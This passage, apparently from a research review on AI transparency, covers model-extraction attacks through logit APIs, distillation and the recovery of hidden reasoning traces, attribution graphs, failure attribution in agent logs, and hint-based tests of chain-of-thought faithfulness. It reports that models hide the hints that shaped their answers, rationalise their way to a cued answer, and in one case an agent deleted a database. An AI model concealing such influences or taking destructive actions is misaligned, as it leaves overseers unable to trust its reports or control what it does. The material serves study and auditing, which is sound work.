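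Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used this to recover part of several commercial models. The 100,000 or so scores are all calculated from a much shorter list of internal numbers, and with enough scores one can work out the list's length. This length, called the model's width, gives a clue to the model's total size, which companies usually keep secret. The researchers recovered the widths of two older OpenAI models, 1,024 and 2,048, for under $20, along with the whole final layer of each, apart from an unknown change of coordinates. They also found the exact width of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI confirmed and asked them not to publish.

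Carlini and colleagues worked with OpenAI's permission and deleted the data afterwards. They recovered only one layer and saw no obvious way to extend the attack to the others. They write that there appear to be "no immediate practical consequences" of learning this layer.

OpenAI and Google still changed their interfaces. A customer on OpenAI's developer forum dated OpenAI's change to 3 March in the thread *Logit_bias does not work now*. Logit bias still affected which tokens the model chose, but it no longer affected the probabilities that the interface reported. He had been using the two together to track the probabilities of particular tokens, and he asked for a workaround. *llm api probs*, a technical note on recovering the full set of probabilities, now carries a warning that its methods no longer apply.

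*Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) describes the same weakness and shows that the outputs also act as a signature of the model. A customer could use this signature to notice that a provider had changed the model, and an auditor could use it to check which model was answering without seeing its weights. The paper therefore argues against restricting the interface. Carlini and colleagues estimate that the attack costs about ten times as much without the combination of functions. The fix made copying more expensive but did not prevent it, and it also made honest checks more expensive.

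*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) found that simple statistics can detect a change as small as a single step of further training if the provider still returns some probabilities. With such a test, OpenAI's customers could have detected in April 2025 that GPT-4o had changed, but not that training had made it flatter them. Text alone provides much less evidence of a change, because the same model may word its answer differently each time.

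### Why providers hide reasoning traces

The reasoning traces of language models raise the same conflict on a larger scale. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it showed users a summary instead of the raw trace, citing competitive advantage as one reason. Anthropic and Google at first showed the traces of some models, then switched to summaries in 2025. According to *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, by the software security company Snyk, all three now return the reasoning only in encrypted form.

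The commercial worry is distillation, in which a developer trains one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and other companies of distilling its models. Anthropic is an interested party, but the worry is reasonable. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) cites work in which students matched and sometimes beat their teachers at a fraction of the cost. It also gives a safety reason for secrecy, since students often don't inherit the teacher's training to refuse dangerous requests.

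*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) measured how much a teacher model's traces help a student model learn. It trained three small models on the teacher's full traces, on traces rewritten to teach poorly, or on final answers alone. The table gives their percentage of correct answers on two mathematics tests, GSM8K, which has school word problems, and the harder MATH.

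| Test and student | Full traces | Rewritten traces | Answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama-3.2-1B | 30.1 | 5.9 | 4.2 |
| GSM8K, Llama-3.2-3B | 57.7 | 8.6 | 5.2 |
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 74.9 | 13.6 | 6.1 |
| MATH, Llama-3.2-1B | 8.2 | 5.3 | 6.5 |
| MATH, Llama-3.2-3B | 15.4 | 8.2 | 6.8 |
| MATH, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 44.2 | 13.7 | 10.4 |

The gap between training on full traces and training on bare answers is very large for Qwen but almost zero for the smallest model on the harder test. This gap probably overstates how much the students learned from the teacher. Training a model to print only an answer makes it less likely to work through problems, so some of the gap may come from bare answers making the students worse. The students were also tiny models doing mathematics exercises, so we can't infer from their scores how much a large competitor would gain.

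Hiding the trace doesn't fully protect it either. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (2026) trains a separate model to invent plausible reasoning from the visible question, answer and summary, then uses that invented reasoning as training data. In August 2026, Snyk and its academic partners reported recovering hidden traces from all three companies' models.

Independent evidence on commercial models is scarce, partly because the companies that cite distillation as a reason for secrecy also limit who can measure it. *Hidden Thoughts Are Not Secret* (2026) tested only models with public weights, because the terms of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google restrict reverse engineering and the training of competing models on their output.

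### What defences cost the honest user

The simplest defence is to reveal less in each explanation. When Magara and colleagues removed the ranges from LIME's explanations, the fidelity of the Autolycus attack's copy of one crop model fell from 80 to 40 percent. Their own attack, which doesn't use explanations, reached 92 percent on the same model. A service that removed the ranges would therefore withhold the most concrete part of its explanations from every customer, but stop only the attackers who didn't switch methods.

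Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025), in *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, protect models made of explicit rules against copying by adding true but unnecessary conditions to the reason for a refusal. If the rule refuses everyone with an income below $5,000, the letter might give the reason as "income below $5,000 and age at most 20". Everyone who meets both conditions is refused, so the stated reason is true of the model. In tests on three loan datasets with up to 2,000 queries, an attacker usually got a worse copy of the model from these reasons than from the bare rule, and sometimes one about as poor as with no explanation. The advantage was less clear on the third dataset.

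This protection disadvantages the applicant. If she is 20, she may wait for her birthday and apply again, then be refused again because her age never mattered. Zhong and colleagues would tell her that other reasons may exist, but not which of the stated conditions were irrelevant. Their method also picks the conditions that cover the fewest people. A group of customers needs broad explanations instead, since Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg proved that narrow ones take more cases to audit.

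Another option is to add noise to the attributions. Ben Hmida and colleagues did this, removed extreme and very small values, and adjusted the settings of the explanation methods. They report that membership leakage fell by 46.5 to 95 percent, with an average loss of usefulness of no more than 3.3 percent. But they measured usefulness by how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. An explanation that gave every applicant the same numbers would get a perfect score, so we don't know how much less useful the explanations became to readers. The usual alternative, training the model itself with mathematically guaranteed privacy, reduced the model's performance by 2.5 to 10 percent in their tests.

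A defence that protects training data may do nothing to prevent copying of the model. *SoK* describes one extraction attack in which altering the explanations changed the copy's accuracy by at most 0.65 points. It also reports that counterfactuals with a formal privacy guarantee reduced copying almost to the level seen without explanations, while remaining somewhat useful as advice.

Limits on the number of queries fall hardest on auditors, though they seem fairer to a refused applicant, who needs only one answer. In Le Merrer and Trédan's German example, a tester needed about 1,700 pairs of invented customers, or 3,400 queries, to detect the secret use of sex and marital status. Aïvodji and colleagues made their copy with 1,000 queries, so a limit low enough to stop the copyist would stop the auditor first, unless the provider exempted her. The copyist could also spread his queries over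 several accounts. Carlini and colleagues note that a provider who wants to catch this must pool the queries of all its users, which creates a privacy risk. They also propose a defence that would make a model look wider than it is, which would mislead an honest auditor as much as a thief.

Summaries are the standard compromise for reasoning traces. *Hiding in Plain Sight* warns that they can introduce false statements and obscure key steps. A user who finds an error in a summary can't tell whether the model or the summariser made it.

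Rewriting tries to preserve a trace's content while making it less useful for training a student model. In the table above, it removed most of the Qwen student's gain from full traces. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) reports that its reworded traces impaired students with up to 32 billion parameters. Comparisons of wording and meaning, along with human judgments, indicated that the traces kept their information. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (October 2026) has the same aim.

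Such rewording may lose little for a reader who wants to follow a solution, but it could lose more for an investigator. *Information-Preserving Reformulation* observes that traces are full of "self-talk" that conveys little reasoning, so it is an obvious thing to cut. But after an accident like the one at PocketOS, a doubt expressed in self-talk just before the deletion command might be the most important line in the trace.

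## Experiments with full access: how far behaviour can be traced when nothing is hidden

An investigator of the PocketOS accident who had the agent's complete trace, the model's weights, its training data and every log might still not learn why the agent ran the deletion command. An inspector can check the bank's loan rule in an afternoon because it consists of three weights and a threshold. A large language model has billions of weights, and even the company that trained it can learn almost nothing by reading them. *Tracing Thought in Language Models* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote in April 2025 that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". Even with full access, OpenAI was unsure why GPT-4o had begun to flatter people.

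Disclosure gives investigators material they lack, but if nobody knows how to interpret a system's weights, a court order for them won't explain its behaviour. Experiments in which researchers have full access show how much would stay unexplained even if every provider disclosed its files.

### Inside the network

A language model alternates between attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, and layers of neurons, which process the information at each position. Listing the active neurons explains little, because most neurons take part in many unrelated tasks.

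In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) dealt with this by drawing attribution graphs, diagrams of the intermediate steps between one prompt and one output. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of the company's commercial models. They trained a second network to imitate Haiku's neuron layers with 30 million "features", artificial neurons of which only a few are active at a time. Researchers work out what a feature means from the texts that activate it, and the meaning is often recognisable, such as Texas. The imitation is imperfect, so for each prompt they added "error nodes", corrections that make up the difference but can't be interpreted. They copied the attention patterns from the real model and held them fixed.

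With these corrections the substitute behaves exactly like the original, but only on that one prompt, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes. Holding the attention patterns and some scaling factors fixed makes the links between features linear. One feature's influence on another is then the first feature's strength multiplied by the weight of the link, and the influences on a feature add up to its total input. The loan attribution counted from zero used the same arithmetic. The researchers then remove the weak links, group features with related meanings by hand, and draw what is left.

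Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". A shortcut that bypasses the Texas features operates at the same time.

The graph describes the substitute, so it is only a hypothesis about Haiku. Lindsey and colleagues tested it by changing the activity inside Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, Haiku named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, it answered with something that was not a capital. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, taken from a prompt about Oakland, it answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the Texas step helped to cause the original answer, because Haiku gave the specific wrong answer implied by the graph.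 Some of the other checks are weaker because the method of intervention guarantees that certain effects within the network will agree with the graph. The researchers therefore put most trust in changes to the final output.

The graphs gave the researchers "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from these successes, and wrote that even in these cases they found only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The Dallas prompt is also one short sentence, and its graph explains one word, whereas the PocketOS agent issued the deletion command after a whole working session.

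Later work filled some of the gaps. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) found a way to explain the attention patterns that the original method had only copied, and in spring 2026 Neuronpedia, a public platform for such tools, announced tracing with attention. *ADAG* (2026) automates the grouping and labelling of features. The November 2025 paper *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* does something similar and reports how much its simplified graphs cover. On two prompts about capitals, the graphs averaged 0.53 for "replacement", the share of the influence between prompt and answer that runs entirely through the parts shown. Nearly half of the influence therefore passed through something the graphs left unexplained, even though this kind of question suits the method best. When *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extended the graphs to a model that also accepts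 images, human experts still had to work out the final diagram.

Drawing such a graph requires the weights, the complete prompt with any hidden instructions, and enough computing power to train the substitute. A provider could do this privately and publish only the diagram. Anthropic has gone some way towards this. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the model in the PocketOS case, it describes experimenting with attribution graphs when assessing the model's safety. A diagram of a few dozen concepts probably gives a rival little to copy. But readers would have to accept the provider's choice of labels and groups, which Lindsey and colleagues admit is subjective, and they could not repeat the interventions.

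### From an output to the training data

Haiku's link between Dallas and Texas must come from its training. The direct way to test whether a document contributed to the link is to train the model again without that document. The bank could test its loan rule this way by deleting one past borrower's record and recalculating the weights. If only the weight for debt changed, from −3 to −2.9, that record had lowered the refused applicant's score by a tenth of a point. For a language model, the test would take a new training run for every document.

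Influence functions use gradients to estimate the effect of a training example without retraining. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) reports that these functions work on a small scale but need far too much computing for trillions of tokens. The tool it presents looks for matching text instead. It works on the OLMo models of the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes all of its training data. The data for the largest of these models contains 3.2 billion documents with 4.6 trillion tokens.

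OLMoTrace first finds the longest stretches of an answer that appear word for word in the data. It then multiplies the frequencies of the tokens in each stretch and keeps the stretches with the lowest products, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer. These stretches tend to be long and to contain rare words. OLMoTrace fetches up to ten documents for each one, merges overlapping results, and ranks the documents by how well they fit the whole conversation.

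The search is fast because an index sorts every position in the data alphabetically by the text that follows it. The closest match to any phrase is next to where the phrase would go, so the program can look it up as in a dictionary. In a test on 98 conversations, with answers averaging 458 tokens, a search took about four and a half seconds.

The matches can be informative. OLMo correctly solved a mathematics competition problem, and one line of its calculation, the number of ways to choose 4 things from 10, appears verbatim in the data from the last stage of its training. For OLMo's statement that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, a user can open a web page with the same words and judge how reliable the page is. The top document's average relevance, as scored by GPT-4o, was 1.82 out of 3.

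A matching text did not necessarily cause the answer, and Liu and colleagues warn against assuming that it did. OLMo may have learned about the Space Needle from many other pages with different wording, in which case it would have given the same answer without the page that OLMoTrace displays. The search can also miss the real source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. For excerpts longer than 15 tokens, it scored at least 30 points lower than a rival method on a measure of how high the true source ranks, because each renamed variable breaks the match.

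Some causes in training are rewards rather than texts. A search of the training texts for the source of the goblins in the answers of OpenAI's models would presumably have turned up fairy tales and fantasy novels, but not the reward that caused them to appear.

Text matching needs the full training data but not the weights. Any provider that has kept its data could run such a search, as Liu and colleagues note. The result is harder to publish on its own than an attribution graph, because it consists of passages from the secret data, which may contain personal information or copyrighted text. If a provider showed only the addresses of public web pages, users could check a factual claim, but rivals and copyright holders would also learn which pages the provider had used.

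### Which agent and which step

When several agents work together, even knowing which one went wrong and when is useful. Researchers call identifying this failure attribution. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of agents that had to count the films appearing in both of two rankings. One agent fetched a table at step 12, another compared the rankings at step 16, and at step 19 the team answered five, when the correct answer was six. The table put *Demon Slayer* in tenth place with *Wonder Woman 1984* just below it, but the agent at step 16 counted *Wonder Woman 1984* among the top ten and left out *Demon Slayer*. Nobody could tell from the final answer alone whether the table or the comparison was at fault.

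The example comes from Who&When, a 2025 dataset of 184 failed runs in which people marked the responsible agent and the decisive step. Language models were poor at finding these in the first attempts. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) gives the original results as 25.5 percent of steps correct on one part of the dataset and 8.8 percent on the other.

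Accuracy has roughly doubled since. In *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), Bakish, Dudai and colleagues have a model map which steps used the results of earlier ones, then work backwards from the failure while checking the log. With Claude Opus 5, this identified the step at fault 55.2 percent of the time in systems assembled by a program and 29.3 percent in hand-built ones. Much of the progress comes from better models, since Opus 5 scored 46.4 and 22.4 percent when it read only the raw log. Deng and colleagues also map how steps depend on each other. Across the whole dataset, their best version identified the right agent 72.3 percent of the time and the right step 52.7 percent.

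Part of the difficulty is that the Who&When logs contain what each agent wrote but not what it received. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) judged that nobody could reliably find the cause from such logs in at least 21 percent of the cases. They collected 220 new failures with complete records and measured how accuracy changed when they withheld parts of those records. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

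| What the diagnosing model received | Agent | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54 | 17 |
| Outputs and a description of the task and system | 56 | 19 |
| Outputs and inputs | 57 | 23 |
| The complete record | 66 | 30 |
| The complete record and the ability to rerun the system | 67 | 33 |

The diagnosing model also had the correct answer to each task. Without the answers, the step scores in the last two rows fall to 26 and 28 percent.

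This experiment comes close to measuring the effects of secrecy and lack of understanding separately. Withholding the inputs and the description lowered the score by 13 points, but the model still got 70 percent of the steps wrong with nothing withheld. The models were from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably do better. Some of the apparent errors may also be mistakes in the answer key. When the human experts first labelled the steps independently, their agreement was 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

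Experts can disagree because "the decisive step" has more than one reasonable meaning. Suppose one agent invents a fact and another, whose job is to check facts, lets it through. Deng and colleagues look for the earliest error whose correction would have saved the run, so they would blame the agent that invented the fact. Chen and colleagues would blame the checker, since the run could still have recovered until the check failed. More access would not resolve this disagreement, because it is about who ought to have prevented the failure.

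### Running the failure again

One way to get firmer labels is to create the failures deliberately. *Who&When Pro*, a much larger dataset from 2026, replays a successful run exactly up to a certain step and inserts an error there. According to *ReCast* (2026), it keeps the run only if the error makes it fail, so the cause is known in advance. The dataset contains 12,326 such runs. On 300 of them, DeFA found up to 80.3 percent of the steps where errors had been inserted. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) describes the runs with a single agent as nearly solved.

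However, inserted errors can leave marks that reveal where they are. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, trained a simple word-counting program that examined each step's reasoning separately, so it could not detect contradictions between steps. It still found 95 to 100 percent of the errors in two of the dataset's agent systems. In one of these systems, the agent's written reasoning stopped after the inserted error, so choosing the last step with any reasoning was correct 99.7 percent of the time. Language models trained on these labels scored almost 100 percent, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 points when Xu and Gao added reasoning to the later steps.

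Models without such training lost at most 9 points. DeFA uses models of this kind, so the marks probably don't explain its 80 percent. But the same method found only about half of the steps in Who&When, where the agents made their own mistakes, and that result is the better guide to a real accident.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that reading a finished log cannot show whether an event caused a failure or merely preceded it. They want investigators to restore the state just before the agent acted, change only the suspected cause in what the agent sees, and let it continue. For PocketOS, this could mean removing the credentials error from the agent's history and rerunning the agent many times in a sealed copy of the system. If the agent deleted the database as often without the error message as with it, the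 message did not cause the deletion.

In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) built a test on this principle. They let small models run the back office of a simulated online shop and collected 62 tasks that the models consistently failed. Thirteen leading models then read each failed run, chose one step and proposed a different action for it. The program restored the shop to its state before that step, substituted the new action and let the original agent continue. It did this five times for each proposed action. The score is the success rate with the new action minus the success rate when the old action is replayed. If the agent succeeds four times out of five with the new action and never with the old, the diagnosis scores 80 points.

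Grok 4.7 scored highest, averaging 51.3 points, but the differences between models were too small to rank them reliably. For five of the failures, none of the thirteen models found a repair. As Canale and Soulis acknowledge, a repair shows that a different action at that step would have rescued the run, but the original mistake may have come earlier.

The simulated shop always responds in the same way, so the program can restore it perfectly. Pakhomov and Nijkamp show how restoration can go wrong when a system is partly random. They saved snapshots of 24 states in a test environment whose tools sometimes fail at random, and restored each one five times. The five copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5 percent of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20 percent of the time. The snapshots had left out the current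 position in the computer's sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers saved that too, every copy matched the original. Checking only that the copies agreed with each other would not have revealed the problem.

Exact replay may be impossible with a model that customers reach over the internet, because its answers vary. An investigator can then only compare how often the failure occurs with and without the suspected cause. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) does this by rerunning the agent's choice at one step many times and measuring how the outcomes shift. Pakhomov and Nijkamp note that the method has so far been validated on only two artificial examples.

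Tracing a mistake by reading logs requires complete logs, including hidden instructions and everything the tools returned. Rerunning the system also requires the same version of the model and a working copy of the software around it, and the provider and the deployer may each hold only part of this. A company that had all of it could keep the logs and weights secret and publish only the step, the change it made there and the two success rates. That would show where the mistake happened but not why the model made it. Even the kind of mistake is hard to establish. When Deng and colleagues also had DeFA choose a category for each error, such as a hallucination or a wrong use of a tool, it was right for at most 41 percent of the runs.

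## Experiments on whether partial explanations are true and useful

A refused loan applicant can't rerun the bank's software or read its logs, but she gets a letter with a few reasons. Someone who asks a chatbot for advice gets an answer, sometimes with a summary of the reasoning that came before it. Researchers have tested whether such explanations are faithful to how the system reached its output and, less often, whether they help people do anything they couldn't do before.

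### Fitting a simple rule around one person

LIME (2016) is a popular way of producing such reasons and needs only black-box access to a model of any kind. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) sets out its steps. To explain one applicant's result, LIME generates many similar applicants by changing her figures at random and records the model's output for each. A generated applicant at distance d from the real one gets a weight of exp(−d²/σ²), where σ sets the size of the neighbourhood. At a distance of σ, a generated applicant counts 37 percent as much as an exact copy, and at twice that distance only 2 percent. LIME then finds the linear rule that best fits the weighted outputs, with a penalty that pushes small coefficients towards zero, and reports the inputs with the largest coefficients.

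This works well for the bank's three-term rule, whose weights are the same for every applicant. If the software returns scores, LIME gets weights close to 2, −3 and 1. It works less well for the version whose deduction for debt rises from 3 to 5 points per unit above a debt of 2. For an applicant with a debt of exactly 2, half of the invented neighbours have less debt and half have more, and LIME gives debt a weight of about −4. That is wrong in both directions, since she would gain 3 points for each unit she repaid and lose 5 for each further unit she borrowed. For an applicant with a debt of 1.5, the explanation depends on the choice of σ, since a small σ gives the correct −3 and a very large one gives nearly −4.

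If the software returns only "accept" or "refuse" and a refused applicant is far from the threshold, the bank refuses all of LIME's invented neighbours too, so none of the inputs seems to matter. Yadav and colleagues describe a variant that first looks for the nearest applicant with the opposite decision, then draws its neighbours around that person. LIME also picks the neighbours at random, so two runs on the same case can give different reasons.

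In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) scored ten explanation methods from 1 to 5. LIME got 1 for both stability and resistance to manipulation, while SHAP got 4 for both. SHAP also got 5 for naming only features that matter and for not missing any. The scores are the researchers' own judgments of the literature, made by revising a first draft from ChatGPT. The top scores apply only to exact SHAP values, not to the approximations that many programs compute. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem applies even to exact values, so they can't guarantee that an applicant learns whether a small repayment would help her.

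### Innocent explanations for biased models

In 2020 Slack and colleagues used real data on criminal defendants and bank customers to build models that judged people by race or sex. They showed that LIME and SHAP could attribute these models' decisions to harmless features instead. Le Merrer and Trédan had already proved that a provider can always invent an innocent rule to fit a single refusal. The 2020 result was worse for auditors because it also applied when they ran the explanation tool themselves.

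Yadav and colleagues cite several later studies that manipulated explanations in realistic settings. Secrecy makes this easier, since a provider can explain a different model from the one it uses to make decisions, or change the model after an audit. Even a provider with a single model can choose σ and the other settings that make its decisions look best. A bank has a motive to do this, because a rejected applicant could use a true explanation as evidence of discrimination. These experiments show what a dishonest provider could do but don't estimate how many do it.

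### Planting a cause

Language models write something like an explanation in their reasoning traces without being asked for one. Nobody can check a trace against the real causes of an answer, because even full access to the model reveals only some of them. Researchers therefore introduce a cause themselves and check whether the trace mentions it.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) used the standard design, giving a model a multiple-choice question and then the same question with a hint pointing to a particular wrong answer. In different versions, he told the model that a Stanford professor favoured that answer, that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation, or that it came from an answer key obtained without permission. In another version, he placed the answer in a block of data about the question. If the model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the switch. A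 second model then judged whether the trace acknowledged the hint's influence.

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic had used this design on two models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that changed its answers 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 percent of the time. Young tested twelve models with public weights on 498 questions and collected 10,276 cases in which a hint changed the answer. Acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size made little difference.

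DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hints 74.8 percent of the time in Young's test, nearly double its earlier rate. Young's hints were more explicit, the hosting service may have updated the model, and his judge may have applied a looser standard for what counts as an acknowledgement, so the increase doesn't show that the model had become more likely to disclose the hints it used.

The share of traces counted as faithful depends heavily on the judge. In a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young scored the same 10,276 traces in different ways. One method searched for keywords such as "professor" and passed unclear cases to a panel of three language models. The other asked a single model, Claude Sonnet 4, whether the answer depended on the hint. The table gives the percentage of traces that each method counted as faithful.

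| Hint | Switched answers | Word search and panel | Single judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 2,034 | 97.3 | 53.9 |
| The model's own earlier answer | 650 | 68.6 | 35.5 |
| Data attached to the question | 1,531 | 60.4 | 69.9 |
| What the automatic grader expects | 2,829 | 80.6 | 77.7 |
| An answer key obtained without permission | 3,232 | 88.4 | 79.4 |
| All hints | 10,276 | 82.6 | 69.7 |

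The two methods disagree mostly about traces that mention the hint without presenting it as a reason. When the hint was the professor's opinion, 883 traces satisfied only the word search and panel, and 2 satisfied only the single judge. The ranking of models also depends on the method. Qwen3.5-27B came first by one and seventh by the other. For an investigator, a mention of the professor may be enough, because she then knows what to remove before rerunning the question. A user who reads the trace to find out why she got this answer needs the stricter standard.

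### The newest models

Redwood Research (2026), in *hint based cot faithfulness evals still mostly work*, tested ten Claude models and twenty others and found that all thirty still followed hints. The newer Claude models did so less often than the older ones, but much more than "essentially not at all", the phrase in one of Anthropic's documents. Anthropic had written in its documentation for recent models that tests of this kind no longer worked because Claude had almost stopped following the hints.

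OpenAI's models seem to have become less likely to acknowledge hints. GPT-5 was fairly faithful, while the newest GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints more often than most other models and rarely acknowledged them. Redwood also found that every model was more faithful after following a wrong hint than a right one, with a median difference of 34 percentage points. Some of the models given right hints had probably solved the question without help on the second attempt, but the difference was still 19 points after Redwood removed every question that a model could sometimes answer on its own. So if a model takes an answer from a leaked answer key, its trace is less likely to reveal this when the answer is correct than when it is wrong.

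An automated research system ran the Redwood experiments from human designs, and the researcher in charge was about 85 percent confident in all the basic conclusions. He couldn't reproduce the 2025 figures for DeepSeek-R1 with a current judge, but he got close to the published rate with Claude 3 Opus, a model from the period of the original test. Some of the apparent progress since 2025 may therefore be due to changes in the judges.

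For the newest commercial models, the judge reads only a summary, which may leave out a hint mentioned in the hidden reasoning. Snyk found that the summaries were about a fifth as long as the hidden reasoning and had flaws one would expect if a weaker model had written them.

Many users don't even read the summary. Young searched for the telltale words in both the trace and the final answer. On average, about 87.5 percent of traces contained them, compared with 28.6 percent of answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, a model that OpenAI released with public weights, the figures were 93 percent and zero. A word search is a crude measure, but the gap appeared in all twelve models. An affected person who sees only the final answer is therefore likely to miss the influence even when it appears in the trace.

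### Incomplete or untrue

A trace that leaves out the hint may still describe real steps towards the answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint test wrongly classifies incomplete explanations as unfaithful. A network computes many things in parallel, and any short text must omit most of them. They took traces that had failed the hint test, from three small models, and ran other tests on them. In one, they replaced the whole trace with three dots and checked whether the answer changed. In another, they made the model unlearn a single step of its reasoning. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the traces they could examine this way contained a step that affected the answer.

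Zaman and Srivastava also asked each question many times. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the probability that at least one of 16 traces mentioned it rose to nearly 90 percent for one model but stayed below 50 percent for the other two. They take the rise as a sign that the single traces were merely incomplete. This is weak evidence, because any model that sometimes mentions the hint is more likely to do so at least once in 16 attempts than in one. A model that mentioned it 13 percent of the time on every question would reach 89 percent. Extra attempts made hardly any difference with the other two kinds of hint. An applicant or an accident investigator also usually has only one trace.

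*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) gives a reason to worry about the steps that the trace does contain. It compared 100 questions with and without a cue to the answer and looked for steps that affected the outcome. Adding the cue greatly reduced their number, even on the 37 questions where the model had already given the cued answer without help. A reader could read all of such a trace and find nothing wrong with it, although most of the steps had made no difference.

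Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) show in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* that training can produce this kind of rationalisation. They tested OLMo-3, whose developers have published versions from several stages of its training. After the first stage of training on example answers, the model often worked out the right answer, identified the conflict with the hint, and wrote that it would follow the hint anyway. After the next stage, which trains a model to prefer some answers over others, it followed hints less often but was more likely to rework the solution in its trace until it reached the hinted answer. Adjusted for chance, the share of followed hints that the traces concealed rose from 43 to 57 percent.

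### When the model needs the trace

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, suggests in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* thinking of the trace more as a scratchpad than as a story about the model's reasoning. On this view, a trace is most informative when the model needs it to complete the task.

In their main experiment, Dhoot and colleagues tested this idea on eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. They used questions that each model could usually answer correctly, and hints that pointed to a wrong answer. Simple hints stated that answer, while complex hints encoded it as a sum of letters, such as X + D. Each letter stands for a number, counting from A as 0, so X + D is 23 + 3 = 26. Dividing 26 by 4 leaves a remainder of 2, which stands for option C.

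All eleven models followed simple hints more often than chance would explain. The researchers measured how often each model followed a hint without acknowledging it, then subtracted how often it chose the same answer with no hint. For simple hints, the difference ranged from 3 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B to 38 for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5's interface shows only summaries of its reasoning, which could account for some of the missing acknowledgments. With complex hints, the difference fell close to zero for most models and to 5 points for GPT-5.5. Opus 4.8 still followed many complex hints but almost always wrote out the calculation.

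This is encouraging for investigating an agent's long and difficult plan, because the agent probably had to write some of it down. It helps less with a credit decision, where a model could use an applicant's address or surname without any calculation. Dhoot and colleagues also could not tell whether the models were unable to follow a complex hint silently or were less inclined to follow it once they had worked it out. When the models could decode a hint without writing anything, they usually wrote out the steps anyway. Because they didn't need to, that habit could disappear if a developer trained a model against a system that reads its traces.

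### Influences that arrive through tools

In most of these tests, the hint is in the user's message. But agents get much of their information from files, emails and web pages that they open with tools, and the PocketOS agent found its access token on the user's machine. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested how hints from both sources influence 15 models with public weights. In one case, a model had to advise on a county board's vote about resettling Afghan refugees. The researchers gave it evidence that the user was liberal or conservative, either in the user's message or in a file that a tool returned. The evidence was either a plain summary or raw material, such as a browsing history, from which the model had to infer the user's politics.

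When an answer matched the user's preference, the researchers checked whether the trace contained a decision to tailor it. On all 15 models, traces contained this decision less often when the evidence came through a tool than when it came in the user's message, and less often when the model had to infer the preference. The difference between message and tool was 8 percentage points for one model and 77 for another. Gema and colleagues counted only cases where the model took no firm position without the evidence. But each issue had only two sides, so some answers may have matched the preference by chance.

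When the researchers told the models to name the source of every relevant piece of information and explain how it shaped the answer, the gap between the two channels narrowed in seven models and widened in four. In four of the seven, it narrowed mainly because the traces disclosed less about evidence in the user's message.

The researchers also measured how much the traces helped another language model, GPT-5.6-Luna, tell tailored answers from others. Given one of each, it would rank them correctly 71 to 73 percent of the time with the trace, compared with 50 percent by guessing. The trace added only 1 to 2 points over the conversation and answer alone when the evidence was in the user's message, and it brought no clear improvement when the evidence came from a tool. For this kind of influence, the traces a provider withholds may be less informative than its critics suppose, and an investigator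 would learn more from a log of the files the agent had opened.

### Acceptance and the ability to find mistakes

An explanation can be true without being useful, and people may like one that is neither. In November 2026, ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* announced a study by University College Dublin's business school and Trinity College Dublin. The researchers asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group got no explanation, another learned how the AI worked, and a third learned how it had reached its recommendation.

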